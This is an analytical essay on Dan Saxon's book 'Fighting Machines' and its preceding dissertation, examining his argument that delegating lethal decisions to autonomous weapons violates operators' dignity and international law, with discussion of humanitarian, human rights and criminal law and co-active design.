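# Dan Saxon's "Fighting Machines: Autonomous Weapons and Human Dignity": argument and reception

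## The book, its author and the debate it joined

*Fighting Machines: Autonomous Weapons and Human Dignity*, by Dan Saxon, is a book about international law and weapons that choose their own targets. The University of Pennsylvania Press published it on 3 December 2021, with a copyright date of 2022. Saxon asks whether there are responsibilities of human reasoning that people should never pass to machines. He argues that leaving moral judgment about killing to autonomous weapons erodes human dignity and, with it, international law. He is chiefly concerned with the dignity of the soldiers, commanders and police officers who would otherwise have made the judgment. Most other writers on the subject had worried about the dignity of the people these weapons might kill.

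Saxon defines an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The wording comes from the US Department of Defense and covers weapons that a person supervises and can override. The book calls the lethal kind LAWS, for lethal autonomous weapon systems. According to Tracy Kellmer's post on the publisher's website, *Tracy Picks a Franklin's Fave*, Saxon's introduction also gives the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition, under which the user does not know exactly when, where or how the weapon will attack, because something in its surroundings sets it off. Saxon's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), the doctoral dissertation that preceded the book, reports that British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand a commander's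 broader intent. Far fewer weapons would meet the British definition than the American one, which allowed Saxon to write in 2016 that autonomous weapons were already in use and to give the Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile as an example.

### Saxon's path to the subject

Saxon prosecuted war crimes before turning to autonomous weapons. He earned his law degree in 1988, worked as a deputy district attorney in Reno, Nevada, and later spent nearly five years in Guatemala. There, according to UC Davis School of Law's *International Prosecutor Dan Saxon '88 to Teach at Cambridge*, he helped investigate and prosecute the first trials of Guatemalan officers for abuses against civilians in the country's civil war. In 1998 he joined the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court in The Hague for crimes committed in the wars of the 1990s. He stayed twelve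 years, the last four as a senior prosecutor. He was on the team that prosecuted Slobodan Milošević, and he led the cases against a former interior minister of Macedonia and a former chief of the Yugoslav general staff.

According to his Leiden University staff page, Saxon was legal adviser to the UN Commission of Inquiry for Syria in 2011 and 2012. He taught at Leiden University College in The Hague from 2013 to 2017, then spent five years as senior legal adviser to the Specialist Prosecutor's Office for Kosovo. He held that post when the book came out, and returned to teaching at Leiden in 2022.

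Saxon's interest in weapons technology dates from a year as a visiting professor at Cambridge in 2010 and 2011. He recalls in the preface to his dissertation that an article by another law professor prompted him to edit the volume *International Humanitarian Law and the Changing Technology of War*, one part of which dealt with autonomous weapons. He followed it with an article in 2014 and a book chapter in 2016 on Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, and its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". He defended the dissertation at Leiden on 1 December 2016. He wrote then that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had yet published a monograph on the lawfulness of autonomous weapons.

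### The dispute over a ban

Two opposing positions already existed when Saxon began the dissertation. On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch (2012) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that called for a treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued its directive two days later.

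The case for the ban rested mainly on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires fighters to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbids them to target civilians. It also requires proportionality, which rules out attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition truck beside an inhabited apartment block. The truck is a lawful target, but whether the commander may strike it depends on how many residents the blast is likely to kill and how much the ammunition matters to the fighting, and there is no formula for comparing the two. Human Rights Watch argued that this weighing takes human judgment, which fully autonomous weapons would lack, and that these weapons could not adequately distinguish soldiers from civilians. It also foresaw an accountability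 gap, since prosecutors would struggle to hold a commander, programmer or manufacturer responsible for what the machine did.

The best-known reply came from two scholars of the law of war, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They argued that advocates of a ban had conflated two questions. The first is whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, as biological weapons are, whatever the target. The second is whether someone uses a lawful weapon unlawfully, as a soldier does who shoots a civilian with a rifle. Schmitt and Thurnher accepted that some conceivable autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves, but held that the rest would be unlawful only when commanders used them in breach of existing rules. They concluded that a general ban had no basis in humanitarian law and would deprive armed forces of a tool that could help them obey it. This is a strong answer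 to the claim that all such weapons are already illegal, but a weaker one to the demand for a new treaty, because states may agree to prohibit what the law now permits.

Diplomats took the matter up quickly. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) recounts that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns called for national moratoria in May, and 117 states agreed in November to hold a meeting of experts. The argument also extended to international human rights law, which protects individuals against states in peacetime and, alongside humanitarian law, in war. It therefore came to cover the use of autonomous weapons by police, who face much tighter limits on killing than soldiers.

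Much of the discussion at the experts' meetings was about "meaningful human control", a proposed standard for how far people must be involved in the use of autonomous weapons. It has no agreed definition. In the dissertation Saxon quotes the Israeli delegation, which observed in 2015 that even the states that liked the phrase understood it differently. Ireland endorsed both "meaningful" and "effective" human control, and Poland wanted to add "meaningful state control". Saxon asks whether "meaningful" describes the person who exercises the control or the outcome of the attack, and points out that neither this phrase nor the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a legal standard. The American phrase was still causing problems in January 2026, when US Army War College Press (2026) published a monograph urging the department to define appropriate human judgment.

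Saxon joins neither side. He thinks the usual question, whether a human or a machine should decide to kill, leads to a circular argument between optimists and pessimists about technology. In the preface to the dissertation, he grants that autonomous weapons can be lawful in certain circumstances, a position closer to Schmitt and Thurnher's than to the campaigners'. He worries about speed, because machines that communicate and attack within microseconds leave people no time to think, even people whose job is to supervise them. Schmitt and Thurnher had suggested that future combat might move too fast for human operators to keep up. Saxon accepts this forecast and treats it as the main reason for legal concern.

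### From the dissertation to the book

In 2016 Saxon put forward four propositions, which run in substance as follows.

1. As autonomous weapons get faster, their use will undermine the opportunities for human reasoning, and its value.
2. When their use undermines the value of human reasoning, killing by these weapons will violate human dignity and therefore international law.
3. Their use will undermine the function and application of law.
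4. Designers must build them so that people and machines depend on each other (a "co-active" design), which would slow the weapons to a pace at which people can comply with the law and make the judgments they are better at.

The publisher's description of the book contains three claims. The first and last are close to those in the 2016 dissertation, though the last now includes the idea that people need such designs partly to preserve "their own dignity". The second has changed more. In the dissertation, a killing violates dignity if the weapon's use undermines human reasoning, whereas in the description the transfer of judgment to software is itself the violation. Saxon identifies the victims as the soldiers, commanders and law enforcement officers who historically made the decisions.

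The publisher's description omits the proposition about the function of law. Saxon took that function to be the adjustment of rights between people, and between people and the state, and he feared that those who hand deliberation to a machine lose some of their ability to make those adjustments. The book may still contain the argument, since a publisher's summary can leave arguments out. Saxon was already cautious about the claim in 2016, when he limited it to the "unregulated" use of autonomous weapons in a separate list of nine propositions that accompanied his dissertation.

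The central thesis changed by a few words between the dissertation and the book. In the dissertation, Saxon argues that people must not delegate responsibility for "complex, value-based judgments". The book's first page, as Anna-Katharina Ferl (2022) quotes it in her review of *Fighting Machines*, has "moral judgement" instead. The older phrase describes decisions in which several values compete, and it implies that machines may make simpler ones. The newer phrase focuses on the person who judges. This fits a change in Saxon's idea of dignity. In the dissertation, dignity has two parts, respect for a person's human rights and personal autonomy. In the book, according to Ferl, Saxon follows Kant and understands dignity primarily as moral agency. The new wording makes it harder to separate the decisions people may delegate from those they may not, since almost any decision in war can look like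 a moral one.

The structure barely changed. The book's seven chapters follow the order of the dissertation's chapters two to eight, between a short introduction and a conclusion of four pages:

- Chapter 1 describes the technology. Kellmer mentions ground-based weapons in South Korea and Israel and a swarm of thirteen autonomous boats belonging to the US Navy.
- Chapter 2 follows the idea of dignity from Locke, Rousseau and Kant into treaties and constitutions, and settles its place in international law.
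- Chapter 3 makes the central argument, about the dignity of operators.
- Chapter 4 applies the argument to humanitarian law and the conduct of war.
- Chapter 5 turns to human rights law, and so to policing and counterterrorism.
- Chapter 6 deals with international criminal law and the question of who answers for a crime committed with an autonomous weapon.
- Chapter 7 covers the responsibility of states and arms manufacturers, with principles borrowed from environmental law, such as "polluter pays".

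The main text of Saxon's book runs to about 126 pages, followed by more than 70 pages of notes. According to the chapter list, the criminal law chapter is the longest, at 23 pages, which fits Saxon's background as a prosecutor. The chapter that presents the thesis is the shortest, at 12 pages. Kellmer adds that Saxon calls the book a "predictive legal history". He had used similar words in the dissertation, where he took the idea from Kant. The label is apt because the argument depends on a forecast of how fast these weapons will become and how little room they will leave for thought.

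### Dignity as a legal starting point

To say that a weapon violates dignity "and therefore" international law, Saxon has to show what legal status dignity has. Binding international rules normally come from treaties, custom or general principles that legal systems share. A practice becomes custom when states follow it consistently and believe that the law obliges them to. A few peremptory norms, such as the bans on slavery and torture, override other rules, and no state may depart from them. In the dissertation, Saxon considers dignity under each of these categories and finds that it is not a precise rule under any of them.

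Treaties look like the most promising basis for giving dignity legal force. The member states reaffirm their faith in "the dignity and worth of the human person" in the preamble to the UN Charter, and the drafters of many later treaties took up the idea. But in its 1966 ruling on South West Africa, the International Court of Justice described the preamble as the moral and political basis of the specific rules elsewhere in the Charter. Saxon replies that the border between law and morality is indistinct, and that it would be illogical to deny legal force to a value that states have written into so many treaties, sometimes into the operative articles. His reply shows that dignity has some legal force, but not how much.

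Saxon finds less support in customary international law. He cites a survey by Shultziner and Carmi, who found the term "human dignity" in nearly 85% of national constitutions as of 2012, including all 49 enacted since 2003. Yet governments routinely violate dignity, so on the traditional test for custom there is no rule that they must respect it. He argues only that custom requires states to commit themselves in law to protecting and promoting dignity. He also thinks dignity is too broad to be a general principle of law or a peremptory norm. The ban on torture, by contrast, has reasonably definite content, and dignity is the value behind it.

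Saxon concludes that dignity is a legal starting point, a "guiding legal concept" for making and applying more specific rules. The sentence is unchanged in the book, and Ferl quotes it from page 33.

A starting point of this kind can help clarify a rule that is open to interpretation. The European Convention on Human Rights prohibits degrading treatment without defining it. In *Pretty v United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that treatment may count as degrading when it humiliates a person and diminishes their dignity. Diplomats negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly rely on dignity as a reason to write one rule rather than another.

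An appeal to dignity cannot by itself establish a breach of the law. A lawyer who persuaded a court that a weapon offends dignity would still have to name the rule that its user had broken. Saxon also accepts that dignity is not absolute and that a state may sometimes be justified in infringing it. Its meaning varies between societies, which leads critics to call the concept vacuous, while Saxon considers this flexibility a strength. His conclusion therefore does not follow from dignity's status as a starting point alone. He also needs particular rules of humanitarian, human rights or criminal law that forbid the delegation once judges read them in the light of dignity, and a convincing account of why delegation harms the operator's dignity.

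## Why Saxon says delegating a killing violates the operator's dignity

Saxon arrived at his argument about operators' dignity by rejecting a more familiar one about the dignity of the people whom autonomous weapons kill. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that before a machine starts to use lethal force, a person must judge whether that killing is morally and legally legitimate. In a talk two years later, which Saxon summarises in the dissertation, Asaro based this duty on respect. He argued that people deserve respect before anyone takes away their rights, and that a person about to die deserves a valid reason because death is irrevocable. An algorithm can calculate that someone fits the description of a target, but Asaro thought a human being must still consider the case. He added that algorithms are "locked in", whereas people can grow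 morally.

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, held a similar view. Saxon quotes him as saying that the "flipside of living a dignified life is dying a dignified death", and that machines cannot fathom the importance of life. Later, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns called killing by such machines "death by algorithm". He distinguished whether machines can choose targets as lawfully as soldiers do from whether they should hold the power of life and death at all. He argued that no weapon outside meaningful human control should hold that power, even if such weapons came to target better than people and saved many lives. According to *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog, some governments had by then taken up his reasoning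 in the UN talks on conventional weapons.

### Saxon's objections

Saxon starts with the law of war, which has never required anyone to give a victim reasons. A soldier may kill an enemy soldier without explanation, and civilians who die in a proportionate attack are unlikely to learn why the commander thought it justified. In extreme cases, an army retreating from an invader may even destroy things its own civilians need to survive, without owing them an explanation. A right to a reason would therefore change the law substantially. This is a fair answer to Asaro if he means that someone must tell the victim the reason. But his 2012 article asks only that a person consider the killing beforehand, and commanders who apply the proportionality rule already do something similar.

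Saxon also thinks Asaro confuses losing one's life with losing one's dignity. Survivors of Treblinka told the Soviet journalist Vasily Grossman that it was many times more terrible to live there than to die there. Several courts draw the same distinction. In *Kvočka* (2001), a case about prison camps in Bosnia, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity, a war crime that consists mainly of humiliating or degrading people. The European and Inter-American human rights courts likewise treat the right to life separately from the ban on degrading treatment. When a Turkish father received his son's mutilated body, the European court found that the father had suffered degrading treatment and the dead son had not. Saxon concludes that what matters is how and why someone suffers mistreatment, regardless of whether a person or a machine inflicts it.

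These rulings give Saxon less support than he needs. *Kvočka* establishes that killing does not automatically violate dignity, but the tribunal was not asked about Asaro and Heyns's narrower claim that one way of deciding to kill does. Saxon cites a contrary decision in a footnote. In February 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court called human life the "vital basis" of human dignity and objected that the state would treat the passengers as mere objects by killing them to save people on the ground. The ruling does not bind other states, because the judges were interpreting a national constitution that makes dignity inviolable. But like Asaro and Heyns, they found the offence against dignity in the reasoning behind the killing.

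The case law also creates a problem for Saxon's own thesis. Saxon reports that at the International Criminal Court, the crime of outrages upon personal dignity protects people who belong to the opposing side and are in the perpetrator's power. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon is not in anyone's power and is not being humiliated. If dignity meant only what these courts protect, the operator would have no better claim than the victim. Saxon therefore has to rely on his broader definition, in which dignity includes personal autonomy.

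Saxon's last objection is that many people show no moral growth either. He cites Hannah Arendt and Primo Levi on the ordinary Germans who took part in Nazi crimes or kept silent about them, and a British soldier who recalled that the Germans on the Somme, some with their hands up, "had to be killed". He also gives examples of mercy. At Fredericksburg in 1862, Confederate troops declined to counter-attack a beaten Union army because, according to one of their officers, they had no appetite for more bloodshed. Saxon grants that a robot would lack this kind of empathy. But he has made human judgment look so unreliable that he can hardly defend it by arguing that people make better decisions about killing than robots do, so he needs to show that judging matters to the person who judges.

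### Two arguments about the operator

Saxon makes two arguments that delegating a killing violates the operator's dignity, but he does not separate them. One is about delegation, and in the dissertation it goes roughly as follows.

1. Dignity includes personal autonomy, and therefore the capacity to reason about values and take responsibility for the result.
2. Hardly any decision is more momentous than the decision to kill.
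3. When armed forces use an autonomous weapon, a computer makes this decision in place of the political and military officials in whose name it kills.
4. Those officials then "cease to be moral agents".
5. The transfer therefore reduces their autonomy and violates their dignity.
6. International law takes dignity as its starting point, so it must limit such transfers.

The fourth step uses the words of Heyns, who told diplomats in Geneva in April 2015 that removing the decision to kill from military officers violates the officers' dignity as well as the victim's. Saxon centres his argument on this point, which Heyns had added to his case about the victim's dignity.

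The other argument is about speed.

1. Speed gives armies an advantage, so they will keep making autonomous weapons faster.
2. These weapons will come to act and react within milliseconds.
3. Even the people who supervise them will be unable to notice a bad decision as it develops, or to stop it.
4. Electronic records may later show the basis for the decision, but its meaning will be lost.
5. People will have fewer occasions to reflect on such decisions and learn from them, and their judgment will suffer.
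6. This loss diminishes the dignity of operators and, Saxon adds, of surviving victims.

The delegation argument depends on what a person gives up by handing over a decision. If it is sound, it applies to weapons already in use. The speed argument is a forecast that may come true for some weapons and not for others. In the dissertation, Saxon gives speed more weight, writing that the speed of these weapons, "and not their autonomy per se", most threatens dignity. He concedes that fast algorithms do no harm, "in a practical and strictly legal sense", when they make the right decisions under the law. On the delegation argument, this concession is incomplete, because the operator has lost something whatever the machine decides.

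### How far the arguments reach

A slow autonomous weapon would separate the argument about speed from the argument about delegation. Saxon does not discuss one in his chapter on dignity, but suppose that a sentry gun on a border identifies an intruder, displays its grounds for firing and then waits ten minutes. If an officer reads the display and lets the gun fire, neither argument has much force, because the officer had time to think and in effect made the decision. If the officer is asleep, the delegation argument applies in full, because nobody is judging even though the gun is just as slow. Saxon seems to agree that the delay helps only if someone uses it, since one of the nine propositions he attached to the dissertation allows autonomous weapons in some circumstances as long as people make the assessments that involve competing values. This is partly why he wants co-active designs.

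Older weapons such as landmines are a harder test, which Saxon again does not apply in that chapter. A soldier who buries a landmine does not know who will step on it, and nobody considers that person's life when it explodes. If operators lose dignity whenever they kill without judging the particular case, landmines look worse than autonomous weapons, which at least check something about the target. Saxon could answer that a mine makes no judgment, so the soldier has not delegated one. But that would imply that a crude autonomous weapon offends dignity less than a sophisticated one, which is hard to believe.

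Long-range artillery raises a similar doubt. In his introduction, Saxon recounts how Allied guns fired 1.5 million shells in the seven days before the infantry attacked on the Somme. The gunners could not have weighed the lives of the individuals they were firing at. He also writes that the mechanised forces of the Second World War and the Cold War had already reduced the common soldier to "a mere adjunct to machinery". If so, the loss he fears began long before autonomous weapons. Sharkey (2018) argues more generally that other weapons also compromise dignity, so opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely exclusively on dignity.

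I think Saxon's best reply would be to distinguish weapons by how much their operators can decide in advance. An artillery commander chooses the place and time of the attack and can weigh the likely harm before anyone fires. An autonomous weapon that searches a city for hours will meet situations its operator never considered, so the delegation argument is strong in that case. The argument is much weaker against a weapon that a commander sends for ten minutes against tanks in an empty desert. On this reading, it supports limits on where, for how long and against what people may use autonomous weapons. It would also count against landmines that stay active for years, an implication Saxon could accept.

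A soldier may also be glad to let the machine decide, and such a soldier is not obviously wronged. Saxon partly answers this objection. He holds that dignity carries an obligation to keep one's personal autonomy, so consent does not settle the matter, and he accepts that the resulting limits may be paternalistic. He cites *Wackenheim v France* (2002), in which a man with dwarfism challenged a French ban on "dwarf tossing", which was his livelihood. The UN Human Rights Committee sided with France. The decision supports a state's power to forbid work it considers degrading, but it does not establish that a willing participant is the victim of a violation.

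Saxon does not consider a commander who thinks hard, concludes that a machine will kill fewer civilians and uses it for that reason. This commander seems to have exercised moral agency in choosing the weapon. In a footnote, Saxon mentions Dan Zupan's view that people who suspend their private judgment in war may be showing "moral humility", which affirms their dignity, but he does not respond to it. His complaint is more convincing for officers whose superiors order them to use the machine when they would rather have decided for themselves.

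### Stronger claims in the book

The book appears to go further than the dissertation. In 2016 Saxon allowed that artificial intelligence might one day equal or surpass the human capacity to reason. According to Ferl's review, he argues in the book that machines will never be able to think and communicate about difficult concepts and values. This gives him a further reason against delegation, because a machine that cannot reason morally will presumably make worse decisions, but progress in AI could undermine that reason. The 2016 argument could still hold if machines reasoned well, because it was about the harm to people who stop reasoning.

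The dissertation and the book also seem to differ on whether autonomous weapons violate dignity as such. Saxon denies it at the beginning and end of the dissertation chapter, but the publisher describes the book as arguing that the use of these weapons to take human life "constitutes a violation of human dignity", and mentions no exceptions. The difference may be smaller than it looks. In the dissertation's introduction, Saxon had already agreed with Asaro and Heyns that killing by autonomous weapons violates dignity, and rejected only their reason. His statements are consistent if "as such" means "in every case", so that the violation occurs when a weapon takes over a judgment about competing values. A publisher's summary could easily omit that condition. The change on machine reasoning is harder to reconcile, though the evidence for it is also second-hand.

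### The replies Saxon expects

Saxon anticipates the objection that people already let machines decide important things. Airliners fly on autopilot, companies were testing driverless cars when he wrote, and in July 2015 the New Horizons spacecraft flew past Pluto under its own computer's control. He answers that these machines follow "mechanical" rules, such as altitude levels and speed limits, whereas a weapon has to apply principles that sometimes contradict each other, in changing circumstances and with lives at stake. The distinction is useful, but not every weapon or civilian machine fits it. A driverless car that must choose whom to endanger does more than follow a speed limit, and a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may do a job close to an autopilot's.

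Another reply is that states need security. Saxon quotes the American lawyer Myres McDougal, who warned in a 1955 article about hydrogen bomb tests that "totalitarians" would not respect limits that defenders of human dignity wrote into the law. Saxon accepts that many states are developing autonomous weapons, and he sees "a certain arrogance" in suggesting that soldiers should go without weapons that might keep them safer. But he calls it folly to destroy dignity and freedom for strategic advantage. This shows what he values, but it gives little help to a commander whose enemy has weapons that react in milliseconds. At the end of the chapter, he admits that arguments from dignity will not easily override an army's need to survive.

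Machines could also spare soldiers trauma, and Saxon grants that they might prevent the revenge killings that sometimes follow it. He answers that dignity involves more than the absence of suffering, because reflecting on what we do is a significant part of human life. He adds in a footnote that painful memories may deter war, as surviving Japanese veterans of the Second World War believe theirs have done. That may be true, but it would mean individual soldiers bear the damage for everyone else's benefit.

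The most difficult objection is that machines may save lives. Saxon concedes in the dissertation that leaving decisions to human soldiers may sometimes lead to more deaths. He replies by citing Heyns, who held that the right to life is properly a right to a dignified life, and that dignity must in some cases prevail over other rights, including the right to life itself. Saxon allows exceptions in extraordinary circumstances, such as some operations to capture or kill a suspect. In his conclusion he goes further and accepts that if "humanity" in war means reducing suffering, it will sometimes require autonomous technology, which he calls a paradox.

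Ferl quotes Saxon's book as saying that "we must choose between different dignities". On her account, one side of the choice is the lives that machines might save now, and the other is people's lasting humanity and their standing as moral agents. Saxon's dissertation describes an earlier choice of this kind. During the American Civil War, it says, Abraham Lincoln refused to return freed slaves to their owners in exchange for Union prisoners, and thousands of prisoners went on suffering in Southern camps. Lincoln had to balance racial justice for one group against humane treatment for another.

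Saxon's own choice is harder to defend than Lincoln's. If a machine would kill two bystanders in an attack and a human crew would kill five, Saxon's position implies that the law should at least sometimes require the crew. Three more deaths would be very hard to justify if the only gain were the crew's standing as moral agents. But Saxon has a larger concern. He fears that delegation will gradually disable people's ability to deal with difficult problems and exercise their rights, which he calls "the antithesis of a democratic society". That would be a serious loss, but in the chapter on dignity he supports this prediction with philosophy and history rather than with studies of how automation affects people's judgment.

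Heyns also accepts that people could die as a result of a ban on full autonomy. But he accepts that risk out of respect for the people whom the weapons might kill, so those who bear the added risk are also the ones being respected. In Saxon's version, civilians bear much of the risk, while the ban mainly preserves the dignity of the people who use the weapons.

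## What the argument requires in war, policing and the courts

Saxon looks in the law of war, human rights law and criminal law for rules that forbid an operator to delegate, and he recommends co-active design as the remedy under all three. He worked out the details in the 2016 dissertation and may have changed some of his conclusions in the book.

### An attack near civilians

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a valley for a mobile rocket launcher and destroy it. The drone finds the launcher beside a school, where several families have taken shelter since the drone took off. Its software recognises the launcher and estimates that a missile would kill eight civilians.

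The main rules are in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and refrain from attacking if the harm would be disproportionate. Whether the estimated eight deaths would be disproportionate depends on the military value of destroying the launcher, which is high if its crew is about to fire on a crowded town and very low if they have run out of rockets. The commander may also consider what the strike contributes to the wider campaign.

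Lawyers disagree even about whether extensive civilian losses can ever be lawful. Saxon reports that the Red Cross commentary on the treaty says they should never be allowed, whereas a later group of experts thought they could be lawful if the military advantage were great enough. Programmers therefore have no accepted rule for how much military advantage justifies a given civilian loss, and so none to put into the software.

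Saxon concludes that a person must judge proportionality, partly because he thought in 2016 that computers lacked the experience and common sense to do it. But he points out that a machine that doesn't need to protect itself can wait, look again and use less force, and that it might one day judge proportionality more accurately than soldiers do. His other reason, the commander's dignity, would still apply if that happened.

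Saxon connects dignity to the law of war through the Martens Clause, first adopted in 1899, which protects people in cases that no treaty covers by appealing to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. He interprets "humanity" in terms of dignity. But he accepts that these phrases do not usually outlaw a weapon by themselves, and that nothing in humanitarian law as such prevents a capable machine from applying the targeting rules. If a drone's software became better than a commander at weighing civilian harm against military advantage, Saxon's legal case for a human decision would depend almost entirely on his reading of the clause.

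William Boothby, a specialist in the law of targeting, has suggested that human planners could do the weighing in advance, by limiting the area, the type of target and the munitions so tightly that every foreseeable attack was lawful. Saxon replies that nobody can foresee everything that happens in a battle. He is right in the valley case, because the families arrived after the planning was over. But he agrees that planning can be enough for a mission in a purely military or thinly populated area.

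### How a co-active design would work

A co-active design treats the person and the machine as a team whose members depend on each other. Saxon drew on interviews with two researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, who opposed the usual aim of giving machines as many tasks as possible and keeping people out of the way. Computers are better at collecting and filtering information, while people are better at recognising context and reasoning creatively. One of the researchers described a machine that can detect when it is operating outside the conditions its designers intended and then request more supervision.

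In the valley, such a drone would detect civilians where its planners had expected none. It would hold its fire and send the commander its images, its casualty estimate and a list of available weapons. The commander could order a smaller missile, wait for the launcher to move, strike at once or call off the attack. The drone would carry out the order and keep reporting so that the commander could change the order if necessary. Waiting for the commander slows the system at this point, though it can still search and calculate at full speed. Saxon describes the arrangement more generally, and his chapter on the law of war does not say how long a commander should have to decide.

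Saxon would leave many other tasks to machines. They can gather data, estimate blast damage and combine intelligence from different sources to identify people and objects as friendly or hostile. They can also take over close-quarters combat far from civilians, where soldiers act mostly on instinct. In the conclusion to the dissertation, Saxon adds food distribution in detention centres. He wants people to keep more responsibility for urban fighting and for security in prisoner-of-war camps, where values constantly conflict.

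Close-quarters combat is a surprising task to hand to a machine, because a soldier in a trench may meet an enemy who is raising his hands. Saxon himself says that launching an autonomous weapon unable to recognise surrender would be unlawful. If he still thinks a machine may kill at close quarters, his thesis does not cover every decision to kill, which makes it narrower and easier to apply. Combining intelligence also takes more judgment than it seems to. If the software mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the commander will make the wrong decision even after weighing the attack carefully.

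### Verbal standards and the problem of speed

Saxon thinks a design requirement would achieve more than phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment". He objects that these phrases are vague and that they leave open whether a crude weapon needs more control than a sophisticated one, and whether a very sophisticated weapon would need any if the results were acceptable. They also don't specify how people and machines are to understand each other during a fight, when the need for human judgment keeps changing and an operator can be busy at a screen without controlling much.

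However, lawyers could argue about the meaning of Saxon's own test, "complex, value-based judgments", for just as long as they could about "meaningful human control". More precise wording is also risky because, as Saxon acknowledges in a footnote, developers can redesign a weapon to escape a very specific restriction. A co-active design may work better as a way of putting meaningful human control into practice than as an alternative to it. Saxon allows for this when he says that such designs would suit the states that favour "meaningful human control".

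Speed is a more serious problem for Saxon. A precaution is "feasible" under Article 57 only if it is practical in the circumstances, including the military ones. If the launcher could fire on the drone within a second of detecting it, the commander might argue that there was no time to consult anyone, and the treaty would support that defence. Saxon asks what "feasible" will mean once reactions take microseconds, but does not answer. He concedes in his conclusion that the benefits of co-active design shrink with each increase in speed, which makes the design least useful in high-speed combat, his main concern.

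Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Saxon wants these reviews to begin at the design stage, cover the software as well as the munitions, and continue after the weapon enters service. He also wants reviewers to insist on a co-active design. But only nine states had told the Red Cross by 2006 that they had a review procedure. Saxon also doubts that the duty binds states outside the treaty, though Schmitt and Thurnher think most lawyers accept that it does.

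### The policing paradox

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police may use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary to protect someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot. They must also plan operations to avoid killing where possible. Saxon cites *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), in which soldiers in Gibraltar shot three members of the Irish Republican Army because they feared the three could detonate a bomb by remote control. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the authorities could have planned the operation to stop the suspects without killing them.

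In 2016 Saxon thought that no machine could judge this kind of necessity, and that using lethal autonomous weapons in policing would therefore be unlawful. His paradox arises if machines become able to make that judgement. An officer who faces an armed suspect may shoot in self-defence. A robot has no life to protect, so it could lawfully kill only if the suspect was an immediate danger to other people nearby. If police sent robots, fewer suspects and fewer officers would die. Since states must keep lethal force to a minimum, human rights law then seems to require police to use robots.

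Saxon resists this conclusion by appealing to the officers' rights to freedom of thought and expression. He argues that freedom of thought includes the ability to work out one's moral and legal responsibilities, and that officers would gradually lose this ability if machines made the difficult decisions. States may not suspend freedom of thought even in an emergency, and Saxon adds that officers cannot waive it, because everyone has an interest in its survival. Freedom of expression contributes less to his case, since he concedes that national security can justify the limits that autonomous weapons place on it.

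Freedom of thought normally protects people from indoctrination and from punishment for their beliefs. Saxon admits that deploying an autonomous weapon is not such a restriction, but argues that it makes the right useless in practice. This extends the right well beyond its usual scope. A police force that disarms its patrol officers also takes away their decisions about when to shoot, but hardly anyone would say that it violates their freedom of thought. Officers' right to think about their responsibilities does not imply a right to be given particular ones.

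Even if officers had a right to practise moral reasoning, it could hardly outweigh a suspect's life. Saxon argues that dignity sometimes takes priority over life, and cites countries that allow doctors to help terminally ill patients die. But those patients choose to die for the sake of their own dignity, while a suspect whom an officer shoots has not agreed to die so that officers can practise moral reasoning. Saxon's concern for society as a whole has more weight, but police can train their judgment in other ways, as pilots do in simulators.

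Saxon may not have to choose between saving lives and protecting freedom of thought, because the robot saves lives mainly by being expendable, and it remains expendable when a person controls it. A police force could send a co-active robot to the door while an officer decides whether it may fire, from a distance safe enough that the officer has no need to shoot in self-defence. The two aims would conflict only where a machine acting alone would save lives better than the robot and officer together, for example when a gunman is about to kill a hostage and there is no time to ask the officer. Saxon accepts that law and dignity might demand autonomous weapons in similar cases, such as the rescue of civilians from an armed group. He adds that commanders need experience to recognise these exceptions, and that they will not gain it if machines do the work every day.

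The same reasoning could extend to war, where soldiers may generally kill enemy fighters without first trying to capture them. In 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross suggested that soldiers should use no more force than is actually necessary, and several military lawyers objected that this brought police rules into war. Saxon thinks expendable machines could make capture less dangerous and so help the stricter rule become customary law.

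### When nobody seems to be guilty

The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2022) observed that nobody disputes that people must remain responsible for autonomous weapons, but that diplomats had paid little attention to how this would work in practice. If the drone in the valley example were fully autonomous, the commander could study the intelligence, choose a suitable weapon and program it with care, and the drone could still mistake a school bus for the launcher and kill the children inside.

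A prosecutor would first consider direct responsibility, which applies to people who commit, plan or order a crime, or contribute to it in certain other ways. The prosecutor must prove both an act and a guilty state of mind. Saxon thinks this would be fairly simple if the commander had sent the drone into a crowded city knowing that it could not tell civilians from soldiers. But the careful commander in the valley neither intended harm to civilians nor had reason to expect it, and so committed no crime.

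Between these two commanders is one who knew that the drone sometimes made such mistakes. The Yugoslavia tribunal could convict people who were aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime would follow. At the International Criminal Court, recklessness is not enough, and the accused must have intended the result or known that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. Saxon adds that people under stress tend to rely on computers and feel less responsible for what happens, which makes intent harder to prove. He does not accept ignorance as an excuse, and would let officers command units that use these weapons only if they understand the weapons well.

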